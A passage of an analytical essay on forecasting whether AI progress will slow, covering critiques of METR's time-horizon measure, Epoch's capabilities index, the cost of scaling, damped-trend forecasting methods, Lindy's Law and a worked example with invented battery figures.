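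METR's current tasks could produce an apparent plateau even if AI kept improving. Once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, a better model can score only slightly higher. Researchers would need harder tasks to tell a real slowdown from the limit of the test.

Even good measurements are of little use for predicting the shape of future progress. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as examiners do for students and exam questions. He then fitted four curves for how ability grows over time. Ability is measured on a logarithmic scale, so steady growth in ability means exponential growth in time horizons.

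| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages, and Moss warns that his uncertainty ranges are too narrow. All four curves fit the data about equally well. A METR researcher replied that measurements going back to 2019 would probably favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but when Moss added the older models, the four curves still fit about equally well. His result supports the modest version of Ge and colleagues' claim, that the record does not rule out a plateau, but it does not support their date for the inflection point.

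In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks to examine whether equal steps on METR's chart are equal improvements. They estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. METR's method assumes that every doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the amount to vary, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. Their version also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the standard method did.

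An AI model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Horizons could jump as models pass through the flat range and then grow more slowly, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's record. Their own estimates of ability, once rescaled, produced a chart almost identical to METR's. The flat range is too narrow to distort the overall trend much. They warn instead about longer tasks, for which nobody has yet measured how difficulty for AI relates to length. If two-day tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than one-day tasks, horizons will leap at that point, but if they are much harder, horizons will stall. Such a stall could look like the top of a sigmoid.

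### Epoch's capabilities index

Epoch offers a second measure that does not rely on human task times. Its capabilities index combines results from many tests by estimating how difficult each test is and how able each model is, so it can still track progress after models get full marks on any one test. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability) showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. In Epoch's figures, the change came in 2024, and since then the capabilities index has risen at a roughly steady pace.

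A steady rise on the index is consistent with a steady doubling of time horizons. Constant progress appears as a straight line on the index and on a logarithmic plot of the horizon. When the horizon is plotted in hours, the same progress appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper, because each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined. Progress that looks unremarkable on the index may therefore look explosive to someone who measures it in hours.

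The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. Around 2024, test designers introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, the skills that developers had begun to train most heavily. A measure that gives these skills more weight over time will show faster progress even if other skills improve at the old rate. This could explain part of the acceleration, but it is not evidence that progress has slowed since.

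### The cost of keeping up the pace

The best current argument for a slowdown is about cost and does not depend on fitting a sigmoid. Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. The argument starts from the scaling laws. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and steady progress requires that cost to triple every year, a single run would cost $729 billion six years later.

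Reasoning models gave developers a temporary way around this. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, a developer can increase it a hundredfold while only roughly doubling the total. Another hundredfold increase would raise the total about fiftyfold. The rapid early gains of reasoning models may therefore have depended on an increase that developers can make only once. Letting a model reason for longer also improves its answers, but the extra computing adds to the cost of every use.

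Ge and colleagues similarly attribute the levelling off they see in base ability to the prohibitive cost of further scaling. Unlike their sigmoid, this explanation identifies the resource that is running out, and forecasters can measure that resource independently.

It is much harder to predict how much progress a given budget will buy. A forecast made in early 2024 from the cost of making models bigger would have missed the gains from reasoning, and another new method could make such forecasts wrong again. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and AI may speed up that work. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters who have studied the matter in detail think computing power can keep growing at its current rate for a few more years as companies build more data centres. That is compatible with Ord's view if the slowdown comes a little later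 than he expects.

Ord's argument is also more about when AI will complete month-long tasks than whether it ever will. If budgets stop multiplying, the scaling laws imply smaller gains each year, but not that progress will stop at any particular task length.

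## Forecasting from a decelerating trend

Even a forecaster who is sure that a technology's yearly gains will keep shrinking has to estimate how quickly. Statisticians who forecast sales for thousands of products at once face the same problem and use a simple rule called the *damped trend*.

### The damped trend

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from a standard method that keeps running estimates of a series' level and slope and extends the slope in a straight line. They added a damping parameter, φ (phi), normally between 0 and 1, which shrinks the slope at each further step. With level S and slope T, the forecast for m steps ahead is

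S + T × (φ + φ² + ... + φ^m)

If the damping parameter φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line, and if φ is 0, it is flat. For values in between, the forecast levels off at S + T × φ/(1 − φ), where S is the current level and T is the current slope. With φ at 0.9, the forecast can never exceed the current level by more than nine times the current slope. The table starts from a level of 100 and a slope of 10.

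| φ | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 108 | 127 | 136 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 137 | 159 | 190 |
| 0.98 | 110 | 147 | 190 | 590 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 200 | none |

Gardner and McKenzie chose φ for each series by minimising the errors of one-step-ahead forecasts. Values of 0.9 and 0.98 give almost the same forecast one step ahead, but their ceilings differ by a factor of three. A forecaster would conclude that a threshold of 200 is unreachable if φ is 0.9 and fairly close if φ is 0.98.

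The method also produces a ceiling where there is none. Path A, the technology that gains 10/n points in year n, gained 2.5 points in its fourth year and 2 in its fifth. A damped trend with φ set to the ratio of those gains, 0.8, would put the ceiling at 30.8 points, a level path A passes in year 12.

The levelling off of a damped forecast is more sensibly read as an average over many possible futures than as a ceiling on progress. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) gives φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods that a trend lasts before it changes, which is nine for a φ of 0.9. If a trend has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step and otherwise stops completely, its average further gain is nine times its slope per step, the same as the total gain in the damped forecast. But it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving at least ten steps and so rising above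 the level at which the forecast flattens.

### How accurate damping is

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 series of the first M competition, a contest led by the statistician Spyros Makridakis to compare forecasting methods. The series included company sales, economic statistics and population figures. The forecasters withheld the last 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months of each series and compared the forecasts with the actual values.

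| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Damping helped more at longer horizons, but only the monthly series were forecast more than eight steps ahead, so the 18-step forecasts cover just a year and a half. The benefit also came mainly from erratic data. In a subset of 111 series, the method damped more than 70 per cent of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20 per cent of the yearly ones, most of which had a strong trend. On those yearly series it was about as accurate as a straight-line forecast. Technology forecasters mostly have yearly data, so the result is less useful to them than the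 overall figures suggest.

When Gardner and McKenzie fitted their model to the 3,003 series from a later contest, M3, it damped the trend in 84 per cent of cases, and in about half of those it left almost no trend. But a rival called the Theta method had been more accurate in the contest. Gardner finds this peculiar, because other statisticians had shown that Theta amounts to a smoothed level plus a straight line with half the slope of the past trend. Over a few years, a halved slope and a fading slope can give similar forecasts, even though a line with the halved slope keeps rising without limit while a fading trend levels off.

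*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) describes a further round of the forecasting contest that also scored the ranges forecasters put around their predictions. A range is more useful than a single predicted line to someone who wants to know whether a trend will cross a threshold. But a contest that checks its forecasts within a few years can't test a claim about an eventual limit.

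### How people extend a trend

People often damp trends when they forecast by eye. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 18 time series to 350 business students. The students' forecasts tended to fall below a fitted straight line when the trend was rising and above it when the trend was falling.

People's forecasts can be too high when a series is already slowing. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) asked people online to act as a company's adviser and forecast eight periods of sales after seeing the previous 50. Participants' forecasts were too low for curves that were getting steeper but too high for curves that were clearly flattening, and noise in the data made both errors larger.

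A second experiment used straight lines and paid people extra for accuracy. The slopes below are in pixels per period.

| True slope | Average forecast slope, little noise | Average forecast slope, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People seemed to adjust every slope towards some typical one, especially when the data were unclear. In a third experiment each person saw only one series, so the other series could not have influenced them. They still forecast too little growth for straight and steepening curves. They forecast too much for the flattening curve, but only when people who gave extreme answers were excluded. The same result in the first experiment holds with everyone included.

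Psychologists disagree about what causes damping. One explanation is that people start from the average of recent values and don't adjust far enough for the trend, which would make damping a bias. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) uses this explanation to model damping. Harvey and Reimers object that too little adjustment can't explain forecasts that rise faster than the curve.

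People may damp trends, forecasting less change than the trend implies, because they combine the data in front of them with what they know about how things usually grow. In a study by Gideon Keren, Israelis damped their forecasts of rising food prices much less than Canadians did, which Keren attributed to Israel's higher inflation. Most natural growth eventually slows, so it is sensible to expect a steep trend to ease, and the success of damped-trend methods in the M forecasting competitions supports this.

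I find this account more convincing, but the habit can still mislead forecasts about a particular technology. In the experiments, the curves continued by the same rule, so any expectation of change counted as an error. Real trends do change, and experience with other trends helps only if they resemble the technology's own. Someone used to fast-moving technologies may expect a slowing one to recover just because the others moved fast.

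### Flattening that came late, and flattening that came

Professional forecasters can also predict too early that a trend will flatten. The hall of fame for mistaken sigmoids in an Astral Codex Ten essay includes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with forecasts from successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. (The essay attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization".) The agency repeatedly forecast that yearly installations would level off or even fall slightly, but they kept growing at about the same rate.

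This kind of error grows quickly. If installations rise by 25 per cent a year, a forecast that they will stay level is only a third of the true figure after five years. The agency's main scenarios work out the effects of policies that governments have adopted or announced, so they are not simply predictions. That makes the individual misses more excusable, but anyone who used the scenarios as forecasts would still have been wrong in the same direction year after year.

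The other example is United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. Successive projections showed the decline slowing soon after the latest data, but it continued at a steady pace. The decline has to stop eventually because a birth rate can't fall below zero, but forecasters couldn't tell from that limit when it would slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the decline may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

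The essay's examples were chosen because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Business forecasts have often erred in the opposite direction. Gardner cites Steven Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes*, which reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets and found that most were too high. Forecasts based on accelerating trends had the largest errors.

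In Gardner's own work on inventories, the expected flattening did come. In the 1980s he managed forecasting projects for the US Navy and worried about overestimates of demand for repair parts, which lead to excess stock. He later compared forecasting methods in a real inventory system. Straight-line trends consistently overestimated demand and would have required what he describes as "ridiculous levels of inventory investment". Damped trends cut the investment needed by 7 per cent, or $30 million, compared with the system's existing method, which forecast no trend. With the same investment as the existing method, damping would have cut the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26.

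These cases probably differ in how steady the trend was. Demand for spare parts is erratic, so a recent rise may be little more than chance. Solar installations had risen and birth rates had fallen at a sustained pace for years. Gardner accepts that damping can underestimate growth when a trend is strong. Gardner and McKenzie saw the same problem in a rival system that damped every series. Its long-range forecasts fell well below strong trends.

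### Lindy's rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. When people lack that understanding, he recommends *Lindy's Law*, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates AI's current trend from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

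The 22 per cent follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted seven years will last at least s more if that fraction is no greater than 7/(7 + s), and the chance of this is

7/(7 + s)

If a trend has lasted seven years, the formula 7/(7 + t) gives the chance that it will last at least t more. The chance of two more years is 7/9, or 78 per cent, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22 per cent. The chance of seven more years is one half, so the median is seven years. The mean is infinite because the formula gives very long durations too much probability for the average to converge. Squaring the formula is the simplest way to get a mean of seven years, and it raises the chance of an end within two years to about 40 per cent. Laplace's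 rule of succession, counting each of the seven years as a success, puts that chance at 20 per cent.

Alexander explains the idea with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, according to a sign beside it, the formula gives about a 1 in 900 million chance that it will erupt in the next hour. The chance rises to 86 per cent if the last eruption was ten minutes ago.

The start of a trend in technology is harder to date. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and other starting dates give very different answers. The table applies the rule to several starting dates for AI and to two cases where progress has stalled or slowed.

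| Trend | Age in 2026 (years) | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, since 1956 | 70 | 3% | 13% |
| Deep learning's rise, since 2012 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", since 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| Reasoning models, since 2024 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| The airspeed plateau, since 1976 | 50 | 4% | 17% |
| A slowdown that began last year | 1 | 67% | 91% |

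These rows describe different trends, and one can end while another continues. Progress from reasoning models could stall next year without ending AI research. So before using the rule, a forecaster has to say which trend matters for the threshold and what would count as its end. Alexander writes about the distribution behind his figure, "what does this even mean in the case of AI? I don't know".

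The assumption that we observe a technological trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start arguing about a trend when something striking happens, such as a sudden acceleration or a disappointing new model. Those moments may be unusual in the trend's history.

Another objection is that Lindy's Law ignores the cost of keeping a trend going. It gives a trend whose yearly cost keeps tripling the same prospects as one that needs a constant budget. Alexander could fairly reply that people who know the costs should use them instead of the rule. But almost everyone knows something about the costs of AI progress, so hardly anyone has reason to rely on the rule alone.

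The last two rows of the table show that the rule doesn't always support optimism. Anyone who uses it to argue that AI progress will probably continue should also accept that the airspeed plateau has an even chance of lasting another fifty years. The rule doesn't support expecting last year's slowdown to be permanent either, because it gives a slowdown that recent an even chance of ending within a year.

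Lindy's Law cannot help settle whether a breakthrough will *ever* come, because it assumes that every plateau ends eventually. Under the law, the chance that a fifty-year plateau lasts another s years is 50/(50 + s), which approaches zero as s grows.

### Reading one slowing series

A forecaster usually knows more about a technology than its age and its recent rate of progress. The next example, with invented figures, shows how to use that knowledge. Engineers want a battery that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), enough for a certain kind of electric aircraft. The record rose from 100 to 300 Wh/kg over ten years and then began to rise more slowly.

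| Year | Record (Wh/kg) | Gain | Research teams | Gain per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 300 at the end | 20 a year on average | 100 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 314 | 14 | 80 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 324 | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| 13 | 331 | 7 | 50 | 0.14 |

The slowdown looks unlikely to be noise. Suppose the yearly gains in the first ten years had a standard deviation of 5, meaning that they typically differed from their average by about that much. If nothing had changed, three years should have brought a gain of about 60, with a standard deviation of 5 × √3, or 8.7. The actual gain was 31. If the gains are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of a shortfall that large is roughly 1 in 2,500. The chance is higher if the three years were picked as the worst of many periods, but still low.

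Climate scientists faced the same question when global warming seemed to pause in the early 2000s. Simulations by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, showed that natural variability could produce decades with no apparent warming even if the long-term rate was 0.2 °C per decade. Lewandowsky (2018) separates three questions that people had confused and that need separate tests: whether warming had stopped, whether it had slowed, and whether it had fallen short of what models predicted. According to the National Academies' workshop report *Frontiers in Decadal Climate Variability* (2016), whether warming had slowed depended on the period and method chosen, and one group of researchers had suggested that biases in the temperature data had caused the slowdown. For the battery, the forecaster should likewise check that laboratories still measure the record in the same way.

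When the battery's growth began to slow depends on the scale. In percentage terms it slowed from the start, from about 20 per cent a year to 7, but in Wh/kg it was steady until year 10. Wh/kg is the natural unit here because aircraft designers need a certain number of Wh/kg. The last three years show a clear slowdown on both scales.

Much of that slowdown came from having fewer teams. If the remaining teams had stayed as productive as before, they would have gained 16, 12 and 10 Wh/kg, or 38 in total. The actual gain fell 29 Wh/kg short of the old trend, with 22 due to the loss of teams and 7 due to lower productivity. A forecaster would still need to know why the teams left.

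All the records so far come from one battery chemistry. A rival chemistry has risen from 160 to 220 Wh/kg in the same three years, but it isn't in the record because it is still behind. At 20 Wh/kg a year, it would reach 400 Wh/kg in nine more years, which is year 22.

The forecaster then looks for a limit that doesn't depend on the curve. Suppose chemists calculate from the properties of the materials that the old chemistry can't exceed 380 Wh/kg and the rival can't exceed 600. The old chemistry will then never reach 400, even if all the teams come back. If the forecaster had used a damped trend instead, with gains shrinking by about 30 per cent a year, the estimated ceiling for the old chemistry would have been about 347. That figure is a poor substitute for the calculated limit because it mainly reflects the departure of the teams rather than a property of the battery.

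The forecaster can now revise the two probabilities separately. In year 10, the old trend pointed to a breakthrough in year 15, and the forecaster gave it a 45 per cent chance of happening by then. To reach 400 Wh/kg by year 15, the rival would now have to gain 90 Wh/kg a year instead of 20. The chance should drop to perhaps 1 per cent, and year 22 becomes a more reasonable central estimate.

Suppose the forecaster had given a 50 per cent chance that the old chemistry would be enough, a 40 per cent chance that it would fail but a successor would succeed, and a 10 per cent chance that the breakthrough would never come. Ruling out the old chemistry leaves odds of 40 to 10, so the chance of an eventual breakthrough falls from 90 to 80 per cent. But the rival's steady progress is also evidence. If such progress is twice as likely when a successor will succeed as when none will, the odds become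 80 to 10, and the chance goes back up to 89 per cent.
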